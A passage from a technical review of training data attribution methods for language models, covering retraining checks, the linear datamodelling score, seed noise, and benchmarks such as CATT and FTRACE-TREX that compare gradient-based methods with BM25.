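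The choice of destination matters just as much. Using step 140,000 instead of 143,000 as the destination left the ranking almost unchanged (correlation 0.997). The correlation fell to −0.17 with step 70,000 and −0.55 with step 30,000, so many passages that moved the model closer to one of those earlier points moved it further from where it was at step 143,000. A high score means that a passage pushed in the direction the model eventually went, but the model might have ended up in the same place without it. Two models can also make nearly the same predictions even when their parameters are far apart.

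## Checking estimates against real training

Checking whether an attribution score is right requires training a model and measuring how its predictions change. Researchers do this in several ways, which measure different effects and require vastly different amounts of training. The table gives the training needed to test 50 passages.

| Check | Effect it measures | Training needed | What agreement does not show |
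|---|---|---|---|
| Single updates from one checkpoint | One-step | 50 updates | Whether later training preserves the change |
| Continuing to train the final model with and without each passage | Further-training | 51 short runs per seed | What the passage contributed to the model in the first place |
| Replaying a run with one batch changed | Single-step removal | Up to 50 replays per seed | Whether the result holds for other data orders |
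| Retraining without each passage | Removal | 51 full runs per seed | Whether the result holds for a larger corpus |
| Retraining on random subsets | Removal of large groups | Often 100 or more subsets, with several seeds each | Whether the score of any single passage is right |

A score can pass one of these checks and fail another.

### Continuing to train the final model

Wei and colleagues tested eight gradient-based methods against the further-training effect. They used four small networks trained on tables of data, an image classifier, and BERT, an older language model fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. For each model, they left out 50 or 100 training examples, one at a time, and recorded how the loss on test examples changed as training continued.

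To remove an example from training, Wei and colleagues subtracted a small multiple of its loss from the loss of every batch. Over one pass through the data, these subtractions cancel the weight the example would normally have. Dropping the example from its own batch would have made the result depend on where that batch fell in the random order. The researchers also repeated every run with 100 random orders. For BERT, one run took 12 minutes, so testing 50 examples with 100 orders each took about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor.

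In their main results, Wei and colleagues removed the drift caused by extra training alone by subtracting the average over all the leave-one-out runs. The more obvious method is to subtract the result of continuing on the full training set, but on BERT and one of the tables this left an offset, shared by all the examples, that changed during training and made the comparison very noisy. Subtracting the average can change the sign of an effect. Suppose leaving out each of three examples raises the test loss by 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10. The average is 0.07, so the adjusted effects are −0.02, −0.01 and +0.03. The order is preserved, but two examples whose removal makes the model worse now have negative values. The main results therefore test whether one example matters more than another, not whether it helps or harms.

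The comparison between estimated and measured effects used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and ignores their overall size. On the tabular data, gradient dot products agreed closely with the measured effects early in training, but this agreement declined, faster for some datasets than for others. The agreement for influence functions was steadier and sometimes improved with more training, but it never reached the dot products' peak.

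This is roughly what the derivations predict, because the curvature that dot products ignore matters more as the parameters move further. The derivations do not explain why influence functions agreed so poorly even at their best. DataInf, a low-compute approximation to influence functions, behaved almost exactly like a dot product (their cosine similarity was usually above 0.95), so its curvature correction apparently changed very little.

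Agreement was much lower for the image classifier and BERT than for the tabular data. For BERT, nearly all the left-out examples had effects close to zero, and only one or two at each end stood out, so the cosine similarity depends almost entirely on whether a method gets those few examples right. Wei and colleagues concede that, for these two models, one could say the methods do not resemble further training at all.

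Averaging over more random orders increased the agreement for every dataset, and the gain was especially large for BERT. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 orders. With 10 orders, the BERT experiment would have taken about 100 hours instead of 1,000.

On two of the tabular datasets, Wei and colleagues also measured the removal effect by retraining the networks from scratch without each example. The same scores were almost uncorrelated with the results. Noise may be part of the reason, since the effect of one example is small compared with the differences between training runs. But good results on further training are not evidence that a method can identify which examples shaped the original model.

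### Replacing one row of one batch

Speck and Shepard came closest to directly measuring the single-step removal effect in pretraining when they altered one row of the batch at step 200. Their models had 124 million parameters and trained on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. For each of eight seeds, they did one unaltered run, the twin, and three runs that each used a different replacement row. The replacement rows were identical except for a 194-token passage, which described an invented pianist for the Beatles in one row and a real drummer who briefly stood in for Ringo Starr in another, and consisted of random characters in the third.

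All four runs with the same seed had identical parameters at step 199. Speck and Shepard confirmed this by comparing digital fingerprints of the parameters, which matched even across two machines. Any later difference must therefore come from the replaced row.

A model's gain from reading the drummer passage is how much better it predicts that passage than the model that had the same seed but read the pianist passage instead. After fifty steps, the gain averaged 0.039 nats per token for the pianist passage and 0.044 for the drummer passage. That adds up to roughly 8 nats over the whole passage, from a single exposure in which the passage made up less than a thousandth of the batch.

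Comparing the altered models with their unaltered twins would have given the wrong answer. At the end of training, one group of altered models differed from their twins by 0.052 nats on a passage they had never been trained on, in the same direction for all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard attribute this to drift that the altered runs share. The altered models had also all been trained on the same text surrounding the passage, while the twins had not. Comparing two altered models removes both influences.

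The control and the other prose passage are both short biographies of musicians connected with the Beatles, so anything a model could learn equally well from either one cancels out. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of what is specific to each passage. The effect of training on a passage rather than on an unrelated text could be larger.

The overall disturbance to a run does not show what the model learned from the passage. The difference in training loss between an altered run and its twin grew to about 0.01 nats around step 300, then shrank to about 0.0015 by the end. Random characters produced much the same curve as prose, so measuring how far a run has moved from its twin would not distinguish a meaningful passage from gibberish.

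### What the missing effect rules out

At the end of training, the differences were +0.0095 nats for the pianist passage and −0.0093 nats for the drummer passage, both too small for the experiment to detect. How much we can conclude from them depends on the smallest effect the experiment could have detected.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that an experiment would detect at least 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It grows with the variation between seeds and shrinks with the square root of the number of seeds. For eight seeds, it is about 1.16 times the standard deviation of the measured effects. Speck and Shepard report 0.025 nats for the pianist passage and 0.079 nats for the drummer passage. The drummer figure is larger because that passage's effect varied about three times as much between seeds.

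From these figures, the 95% confidence interval for the pianist passage is about −0.009 to 0.028 nats. Its early effect of 0.039 nats therefore did not last in full, but up to 70% of it could have. For the drummer passage, the interval is about −0.067 to 0.048 nats, which includes its full early effect. An attribution method that predicted a lasting effect of 0.02 nats for either passage would be consistent with the data.

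Narrowing the intervals would take a lot of computing time. Detecting an effect of 0.01 nats with the same reliability would take about 40 seeds for the pianist passage and 370 for the drummer passage. Each seed needs two runs of almost 10 hours.

The experiment also tested only one point in training, step 200, when the learning rate had just reached its peak. This is about 2% of the way through the run, so the models had more than 9,000 further steps to forget the passage. A model has less time to forget a passage that appears near the end, but it may also learn less from it because the learning rate is then only about a tenth of its peak. Larger models might retain more from a single exposure. Speck and Shepard used only one pair of prose passages, and they recommend using any further computation to test more pairs rather than more seeds. They also added the measurements of the passages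 themselves after planning the study, so a replication would be useful.

### Inserting and removing facts

Older experiments usually made much larger changes. In 2024 Hoyeon Chang and others (not the group that developed TrackStar) inserted synthetic texts at intermediate stages of pretraining. They varied whether the model saw repetitions or paraphrases and tracked the log-probability of the facts. Repetition, which the Hubble experiments also used, makes an effect easier to detect, but the measured effect is then the combined effect of all the exposures. Speck and Shepard's passages appeared once, which is more typical of pretraining text.

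In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) instead edited real pretraining data. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data and checkpoints. Starting from an early checkpoint, they changed the documents that came next and retrained a 1-billion-parameter model for 500 steps or a 7-billion-parameter model for 150 steps. This measures the removal effect of a group of documents over a short stretch of training.

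The researchers first looked for facts that the model had just learned in a stretch of training, such as which country a town is in. They then replaced every document from that stretch that mentioned both the town and the country (0.5% to 4.7% of the documents). Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the baseline of always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either the town or the country brought accuracy down to that baseline, but required replacing 17% to 44% of the data. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so the edits had not made the model worse at everything.

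The experiment shows that documents mentioning both names helped the model learn the facts but were not its only source. It cannot measure how much any one document contributed, so it is a poor test of individual attribution scores.

Nadkarni and colleagues also found that repeating a run with the same starting checkpoint and the same data in the same order produced different models. They attribute this to how training was spread across many graphics processors. Across three identical runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of accuracy on newly learned items ranged from 2.5 to 4.9 percentage points over three sets of questions. At that scale, fixing the seed may not be enough to make a replay exact, so experimenters have to repeat the unaltered run to measure how much its results vary.

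### The linear datamodelling score

The most common test against retraining is the linear datamodelling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. Instead of removing one passage at a time, it removes many at random and checks whether the scores predict which of the resulting models will do best on a target. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. Half of the data is a common choice.
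2. Train one or more models on each subset, and average their log-probabilities for the target.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the passages it contains.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the sums and the measured log-probabilities.

In symbols, the score for target $q$ is

$$\text{LDS}(q) = \operatorname{corr}_{\text{rank}}\Big(\sum_{z\in S_m}\tau(z,q),\; F_q(S_m)\Big)_{m=1,\dots,M}$$

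where $\tau(z,q)$ is the attribution score of passage $z$ and $F_q(S_m)$ is the target's average log-probability after training on subset $S_m$. Researchers then average the result over many targets. The sum assumes that the effects of different passages add up, as *Daunce* (2025) points out.

Suppose the corpus has four passages, with scores of 0.30 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.05 for C and −0.05 for D. There are six subsets of two passages.

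| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log-probability after training | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.40 | 1 | −1.20 | 1 |
| A, C | 0.35 | 2 | −1.30 | 3 |
| A, D | 0.25 | 3 | −1.25 | 2 |
| B, C | 0.15 | 4 | −1.50 | 5 |
| B, D | 0.05 | 5 | −1.45 | 4 |
| C, D | 0.00 | 6 | −1.60 | 6 |

Four of the ranks are wrong by one place, so the rank correlation is $1 - 6\times4/(6\times35) = 0.89$. This is a high score, but the method ranks C and D in the wrong order. Replacing C with D improves the model whether the other passage is A or B. The LDS stays high because A has such a large effect that the order depends mostly on whether A is present.

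The LDS can also stay the same when the scores change in size or even sign. Multiplying all four scores by ten leaves the ranks unchanged. So does adding 1 to every score, because each subset has two passages and every sum rises by 2. D's score would then be 0.95 instead of −0.05, which would mean D is helpful rather than harmful, but the LDS would still be 0.89.

Another limitation comes from training on half of the data. Removing a passage that has one exact copy in the corpus has almost no effect. But a random half that contains the passage will lack the copy about half the time, and the passage then matters a great deal. A method could therefore do well on the LDS while giving this passage a score that is too high for the full corpus.

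For these reasons, a good LDS is only weak evidence that a method accurately estimates the effect of a single passage. For example, Ma and Nyarko's scores for handwritten digits predicted the results of training on random subsets far better than the results of removing a single example.

The fraction of data removed also affects the result, as Ilyas and Engstrom found with MAGIC, so MAGIC's correlations for 1% removals aren't directly comparable to scores from papers that remove half the data.

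### How seed noise lowers the score

Even a perfect attribution method would not get an LDS of 1 in practice, because it could not predict the random seed's contribution. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f)$$

Here $f$ is the result of one training run on a given subset, and the average is over seeds. A better method can reduce the first term but not the second.

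Vary and colleagues derive how much this noise lowers the correlation. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. If an experimenter averages $R$ seeds for each subset, the correlation becomes

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without noise. The formula applies exactly to the ordinary linear correlation, and rank correlations behave in nearly the same way. Setting $\rho$ to 1 gives the highest correlation that any method could reach on average.

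| Model | $\lambda$ | Maximum with 1 seed | With 5 seeds | With 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, matching questions to answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | Above 0.99 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia articles | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Image classifier | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

A correlation of 0.45 would therefore be close to the best possible for the image classifier with one seed, but mediocre for GPT-2. The two language models probably have less noise because every run starts from the same pretrained parameters, so the seed affects only the fine-tuning. Pretraining from scratch adds variation from random initial parameters.

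Noise is not the main reason current methods score low on language models. In Vary and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.464 with five seeds per subset, and removing the noise would raise this only to about 0.48. The experiment also averaged EK-FAC's estimates over ten separately trained models, which made the estimates less random. With only one model, the LDS would probably be lower.

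Averaging over many seeds takes a lot of compute. The GPT-2 experiment used 400 subsets with 20 seeds each, or 8,000 fine-tuning runs, for a training set of only 4,656 texts. Vary and colleagues propose measuring the noise from the seeds and subtracting it. With two seeds per subset, the difference between the two results shows how much the seed matters. Suppose the two-seed averages have a variance of 0.0012 across subsets and the variance between seeds is 0.0004. The noise contributes half of that 0.0004, or 0.0002, to the variance of the averages, leaving 0.0010 for the effect of the data. An observed correlation of 0.50 then becomes $0.50\times\sqrt{0.0012/0.0010} = 0.55$. When Vary and colleagues used this method to estimate the five-seed LDS, they needed two to five times fewer runs for the same accuracy.

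Using too few subsets causes a separate bias toward zero in the measured rank correlation. If the true value is 0.5, the average result is about 0.46 with 10 subsets and 0.495 with 100. A standard correction removes this bias. For the image classifier, the corrected estimate from 32 subsets was as accurate as the uncorrected estimate from 96.

Testing more targets does not replace training more models. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* notes that all the targets scored on one model share a single training run, so they are not independent repetitions. If that run turned out unusually well, many targets may look better at once.

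### Effects on the variation between runs

Averaging over seeds hides any effect a passage has on the variation between runs, such as the effect Mlodozeniec and colleagues found in their regression problem. An investigator could detect these effects by comparing the variance across runs with and without the passage, or by calculating the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of results, which measures how far one would have to shift to become the other.

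Mlodozeniec and colleagues used estimates from recorded training runs to find handwritten digits whose removal would change the variance a lot but the average only a little. Retraining without those digits confirmed the predicted changes. For a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the distributions they predicted for training without a group of examples were closer to the real ones than the original distribution was. Nobody has shown that this works for a large language model, where even estimating an average can take hundreds of runs.

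*f-INE* (2025) treats influence as a hypothesis test. It compares two distributions of gradient dot products, one calculated with the passage in the training data and one without it. If the distributions overlap almost completely, the passage's apparent influence could be due to chance. The test helps investigators avoid relying on a score that would change with the random seed. But both distributions consist of estimates, so a clear difference between them does not confirm that retraining would change the model's predictions.

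### Removal effects in larger datasets

Nearly all retraining tests use small datasets, and removing training data may have a much smaller effect in large ones. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT found this pattern in image generators, according to WebWire's August 2026 press release *When AI art has no author*. They avoided retraining by building each generator from many smaller parts, each trained on a different slice of the data. To remove an image, they switched off every part that had been trained on it.

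A test of 24 image generators, trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images, measured the largest change that removing any one training image would cause in each generated picture. This change shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law. With large training sets, removing any single image, or even all the images by one artist, often did not change the result.

A generator made of many parts might be unusually insensitive to losing a few of them, so Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 separate models on small datasets. The effect still shrank as the datasets grew. It also shrank when they removed the same fraction of the data each time, so the trend is not simply due to one image being a smaller share of a larger set.

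*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), which reports the same trend, concludes that it undermines leave-one-out analysis for models trained on large datasets. That conclusion is plausible for common content, where thousands of other examples can replace the missing one, but it does not follow for text about something rare. A corpus can grow a hundredfold without gaining a second passage about an obscure person, and removing the only passage could still leave the model unable to give that person's birthplace. The experiments also used image generators, so it is still unknown how quickly removal effects shrink in language models. If they shrink at a similar rate, a method that works on 5,000 pieces of text may have almost nothing to detect in a full pretraining corpus.

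### A protocol for testing estimates

An investigator who wants to test attribution scores for a language model can combine the best features of these experiments:

1. **Choose one effect.** Decide which of the four effects the scores are supposed to estimate, and record the checkpoint, optimizer state, learning rate and target texts.
2. **Choose passages and controls.** Take some passages at random and some with high scores. Give each one a control passage of the same length and style with different content. Speck and Shepard also matched their two prose passages on how much each changed the batch's gradient, to within 0.14%.
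3. **Confirm that the difference starts at zero.** For single updates, run the whole procedure with a learning rate of zero. For a replay, check that the parameters are identical just before the altered batch. If the hardware does not allow exact replays, repeat the unaltered run several times and treat its variation as the noise level.
4. **Vary the step size and the timing.** Measure single updates at the full learning rate, half of it and a quarter of it. In a replay, measure the effect immediately, after about fifty steps and at the end.
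5. **Use several seeds.** For further training, 10 to 20 random orders are a reasonable start. Compare each passage with its control under the same seed. A single update from a fixed checkpoint involves no random order, so repeating it with new seeds requires checkpoints from separate training runs.
6. **Report sizes and signs as well as ranks.** Give each measured effect in nats with a confidence interval, and state the minimum detectable effect for any result near zero. Report the random and high-scoring passages separately.

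The following invented results show why the ranks are not enough.

| Passage | Estimated effect (nats) | Measured effect (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.040 | +0.010 |
| B | +0.020 | +0.005 |
| C | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| D | −0.010 | +0.001 |

The rank correlation is 1 and the cosine similarity is 0.95, but the estimates for A and B are four times too large, and the estimate for D has the wrong sign. These scores are safe to use for finding the most helpful passages, but someone using them to remove harmful passages would delete D, which helps a little.

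## Whether high-scoring passages are the relevant ones

Because retraining takes so much computation, researchers often test attribution methods by choosing a fact that the model should know and checking whether a method's highest-scoring passages state it. Gradient-based methods often do worse on this test than a keyword search.

### Stating a fact and raising its probability

Chang and colleagues searched both the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences of T-REx and all of C4 for passages about their 5,415 facts. For each fact, they noted the rank of the first passage that states it. The mean reciprocal rank averages 1/rank over all facts, so a method scores 1 if that passage always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. They also took tail-patch steps on the ten highest-ranked passages.

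| Collection | Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts stated in the top ten | Tail-patch score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 keyword search | 0.592 | 77.3% | +0.41 |
| Wikipedia sentences | Gecko text similarity | 0.620 | 79.4% | +0.31 |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | +0.90 |
| C4 | BM25 keyword search | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| C4 | Gecko text similarity | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 |
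| C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 |

Keyword search found passages stating the fact far more often than TrackStar did, but TrackStar's passages raised the fact's probability more than twice as much. For C4, a language model judged which passages state a fact. In a manual check, its error rates were 11% and 13% in the two directions, too low to explain keyword search's lead in finding such passages.

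BM25 and TrackStar can rank passages differently without either being wrong. BM25 compares words, so it tends to score a sentence that says where a college is highly, because the sentence usually names both the college and the country. It doesn't use the model, so its ranking is the same whether or not the model has learned the fact. TrackStar uses the finished model's gradients, so a statement of a fact that the model already predicts well can rank below a passage that makes the answer more likely in general.

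Each test also favours one kind of method. The T-REx labels come from automatic name matching, which suits keyword search. The tail-patch score suits gradient-based methods because it measures the effect of a single update.

Many of TrackStar's other passages have some connection to the fact. For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% contained at least part of one of the names. Across all the facts, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer. Some of the rest were bad results. When the model wrongly answered that the word "Présent" is English, one of the top passages was a web page that repeats "this entry is only available in" followed by lists of languages. Chang and colleagues suspect that such pages score highly because small contributions add up over a long passage.

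TrackStar ranked statements of the facts higher as the models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as each model trained on more text. This suggests that better models rely more on passages that state a fact and less on loose associations. But the two measures had not fully converged even in the largest model, which is the one shown in the table.

These results cannot show whether a passage that states a fact should have scored higher under TrackStar, because nobody knows which passages in C4 taught the model that fact. Testing this requires facts whose source in the training data is known.

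### Invented facts

Yu and colleagues taught invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, so that it could learn them only from the documents they supplied. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone. Their benchmark, CATT, has two tasks:

- **Functions.** The documents explain that a made-up function always returns the same made-up value. They take forms such as tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The model then has to complete a sentence such as "The output of f2(67) is", using a wording and a number that none of the documents contain.
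- **Sorting rules.** The documents teach rules such as sending a suitcase to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue if it does not. The test questions use a different word for the object, such as "valise", and a new combination of properties.

The main experiments taught 50 facts at once and varied $N$, the number of documents about each fact. Recall is the share of a fact's $N$ documents that appear among the $N$ highest-scoring ones. A random ranking would have a recall of 0.02.

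TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, compresses gradients with a random projection and applies a curvature correction. On the function task, its recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with fifty, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other standard gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method had a recall above 0.32. BM25 had a recall of 1.00 on both tasks, because a function's name or a rule's property words appear in both the question and the documents.

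Factors other than repetition may also have contributed to the decline. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so each document was used 200 times when there was one per fact but four times when there were fifty. TRAK also compressed each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With 126,976 numbers, its recall was 0.97 for one document per fact and 0.51 for fifty, so compressing to 4,000 numbers accounts for much of its drop in recall.

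Yu and colleagues then added one distractor for every document in the function task. Each distractor was a single sentence, such as "The output of g2(41) is v2", with the same form and answer as a test question but about a different function. TRAK's recall fell to almost zero for every value of $N$. EK-FAC's average recall fell from 0.59 to 0.06, while BM25's was still 0.96.

A high score for a distractor may still be correct. Training on that sentence could make "v2" more likely after "The output of", even though the sentence gives no evidence that f2 returns v2. Models trained with the distractors answered less accurately than models trained without them, so the distractors did not help as a group. But recall does not measure whether any single distractor raised the probability of an answer.

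Recall also doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing a document. If fifty documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them should have almost no effect. CATT therefore tests whether a method can find the source of a fact, which someone tracing an error would want to know.

### Why the training loss hides learned facts

Yu and colleagues traced much of the low recall to two choices that have nothing to do with the Hessian. One is the loss used to compute the gradients. The usual training loss, the negative log-probability of the correct token, is also called cross-entropy. If $y$ is the correct token and $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, the derivative of this loss with respect to the token's logit, $s_i$, is

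$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_i}\big(-\log p_y\big) = \begin{cases} -(1-p_y) & i = y\\ p_i & i\neq y\end{cases}$$

The alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log[p_y/(1-p_y)]$. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_i}\left(-\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}\right) = \begin{cases} -1 & i = y\\ \dfrac{p_i}{1-p_y} & i\neq y\end{cases}$$

For every token, the first of these derivatives equals the second times $1-p_y$. The parameters affect both losses only through the logits, so the full gradients also differ only by this factor.

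Suppose the model gives "USA" a probability of 0.98, "Canada" 0.015 and "France" 0.005, and the passage continues with "USA". The cross-entropy derivatives are (−0.02, 0.015, 0.005), while the log-odds derivatives are 50 times as large, at (−1, 0.75, 0.25). After many passes over a document, a model assigns a probability close to 1 to the token that states the fact, so less predictable words dominate the document's cross-entropy gradient.

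The other choice is how to combine the scores of a document's tokens. The gradient of a document's loss is an average over its $T$ tokens, so its score is too:

$$\text{score}(z,q) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_q^\top H^{-1} g_{z,t}$$

where $g_{z,t}$ is the gradient of the loss on token $t$. If only a few tokens state the fact, the average can bury them.

Suppose a document has 200 tokens. The four that state the fact score 1 each, and the others vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The document's expected average score is 0.02. The average scores of irrelevant documents have a standard deviation of about 0.021, so about one in six of them will exceed 0.02 by chance. If we instead average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the relevant document gets about 0.80 and a typical irrelevant one gets 0.61. The scores of irrelevant documents then have a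 standard deviation of only about 0.05, so very few will reach 0.80.

The two changes work best together. With fifty documents per fact and distractors, the gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. The table gives the recall of several methods before and after both changes, averaged over different values of $N$.

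| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| LoGRA | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.74 | 0.06 → 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| BM25 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Over all three settings, recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, with the smallest gain for TrackStar and the largest for the gradient dot product. The highest-scoring tokens also made more sense. In one document about a sorting rule, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the names of items, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Log-odds gave the highest scores to the words for the correct queue, and the document rose to 12th.

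Distractors caused trouble partly because they are short. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a document about 240, so averaging over tokens gives a distractor's few relevant tokens much more weight. When the dot product used log-odds over all tokens, replacing the average with a sum raised its recall with distractors from 0.05 to 0.85.

Scores that leave out $1-p_y$ have higher recall, but they no longer estimate the one-step effect on the finished model, because that factor is part of a real update. They might still be better at finding the passages from which the model learned a fact earlier in training, but higher recall alone doesn't show this. Showing it requires retraining the model without those passages.

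### Removing the passages and retraining

Yu and colleagues ran this test on FTRACE-TREX, an older benchmark based on T-REx. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on about 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned. The benchmark marks 11,522 training examples as stating one of these facts. They used each attribution method to select the same number of examples, removed them, and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest. They repeated this with eight seeds for the gradient-based methods and up to three for the others. A model retrained on all the data answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly on average, and the table gives the drop from that baseline.

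| Examples removed | Share of the marked examples removed | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 |
| Gradient dot product, original | 8% | 7 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds | 17% | 22 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| All marked examples | 100% | 9 |

TRAK already computes its gradients from log-odds, but it multiplies each score by one minus the example's average probability, which restores the penalty for confident predictions. Removing this factor raised the drop from 8 to 40 points. Using only the top ten tokens made little further difference on this benchmark. With both changes, the drop was 46 points for EK-FAC and 23 for the dot product.

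In the last row, removing every example marked as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, so the model could still learn most of the answers from other text. The removals chosen with the log-odds version of TRAK included fewer than a quarter of those examples but lowered accuracy over four times as much. This is stronger evidence than a tail-patch score that a passage can influence an answer without stating it, because it comes from repeating the full fine-tuning.

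Removing the examples also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kinds as the 50, such as other people's birthplaces. The drop was 8 to 15 points for the log-odds rankings. Accuracy on different kinds of facts changed by at most 4 points. Many of the influential examples therefore seem to teach what sort of answer a question calls for, which the model needs as well as the fact itself.

The gains may not carry over to ordinary language models. Both experiments used fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and CATT's questions have single-token answers. Results on the sorting rules improved with more than ten top tokens, but an investigator who doesn't already know the sources has no obvious way to choose the number. The CATT models were also unusual. One model for each version of the tasks was tested on MMLU-Pro, which measures general knowledge and reasoning, and these models scored 16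 to 30 points below the original Qwen model. Even with both changes, no gradient-based method came close to BM25 on the sorting rules.

### Grammar and facts in pretraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a similar test on models they pretrained from scratch. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus after using automatic filters to remove every sentence they could find with a certain property. If only the model trained on the full corpus gets a test question right, the removed sentences probably taught it the answer, and an attribution method should rank them highly.

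The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For the four grammatical properties, each test was a pair of sentences that differed in one respect, and the model had to give the correct one a higher probability. The other properties were facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. To remove a fact, the researchers took out every sentence containing both names, and also sentences containing only one of them if that name was not too common. They trained a separate model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia because their main corpus, Common Corpus, contained few of the facts.

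Each sentence's score was its influence on the right answer minus its influence on the wrong one, which removes most of the effect of what the two answers have in common. The last column of the table gives the share of top-ten sentences that had the property, for whichever of three gradient-based methods had the highest share.

| Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Top ten with the property |
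|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% |
| "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

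The results for facts are the hardest to interpret because filtering lowered accuracy so little. Only 261 facts in the Wikipedia experiment and 52 in the other met the condition that the full model got the fact right and the filtered model got it wrong. A top-ten sentence also counted as a success only if it contained both names, even though the filter had removed some sentences that contained only one name.

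K-FAC, the simpler predecessor of EK-FAC, did best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest, which suggests that correcting for curvature helps find relevant text as well as predict the results of retraining. BM25 found sentences like "The boy hurt himself" perfectly, probably because subtracting the two scores leaves only the word "himself" to search for. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts, because it leaves only the answer's name and drops the other name in the fact. BM25 did much better on facts when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct answer alone.

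Many of the other top sentences were still loosely relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" also links a boy with a masculine pronoun, so it could help a model choose "himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained both names and 66% contained only one. Some of these were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame scaling gradients to unit length, which lets a single name dominate the score of a very short sentence. The same scaling greatly improved TrackStar's tail-patch scores on C4, where the problem was overly long passages.

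Removing sentences is the best way to test whether this indirect evidence matters. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, filtered out the direct evidence for 15 grammatical phenomena and selected the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained. Sindlinger and colleagues report that removing such sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. So at least some sentences that a relevance test counts as mistakes contribute to what the model learns.

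The percentages in the table are therefore not error rates for influence. They also come from one training run per corpus size, and the attribution methods searched a sample of about 5 million sentences rather than the whole corpus.

### Negative results and replies

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024; a different Li from the one behind LoRIF) is the study most critical of gradient-based attribution. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters each. They compared RepSim, which measures how similar a model's internal representations of two texts are, with three gradient-based methods: LiSSA and DataInf, which are influence-function methods, and a plain gradient comparison. Each test measured how often the top-ranked training example came from the expected group. The table gives the results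 for Llama 2.

| Expected group | Three gradient-based methods | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Sentences with the same emotion | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Same change to a sentence's grammar | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
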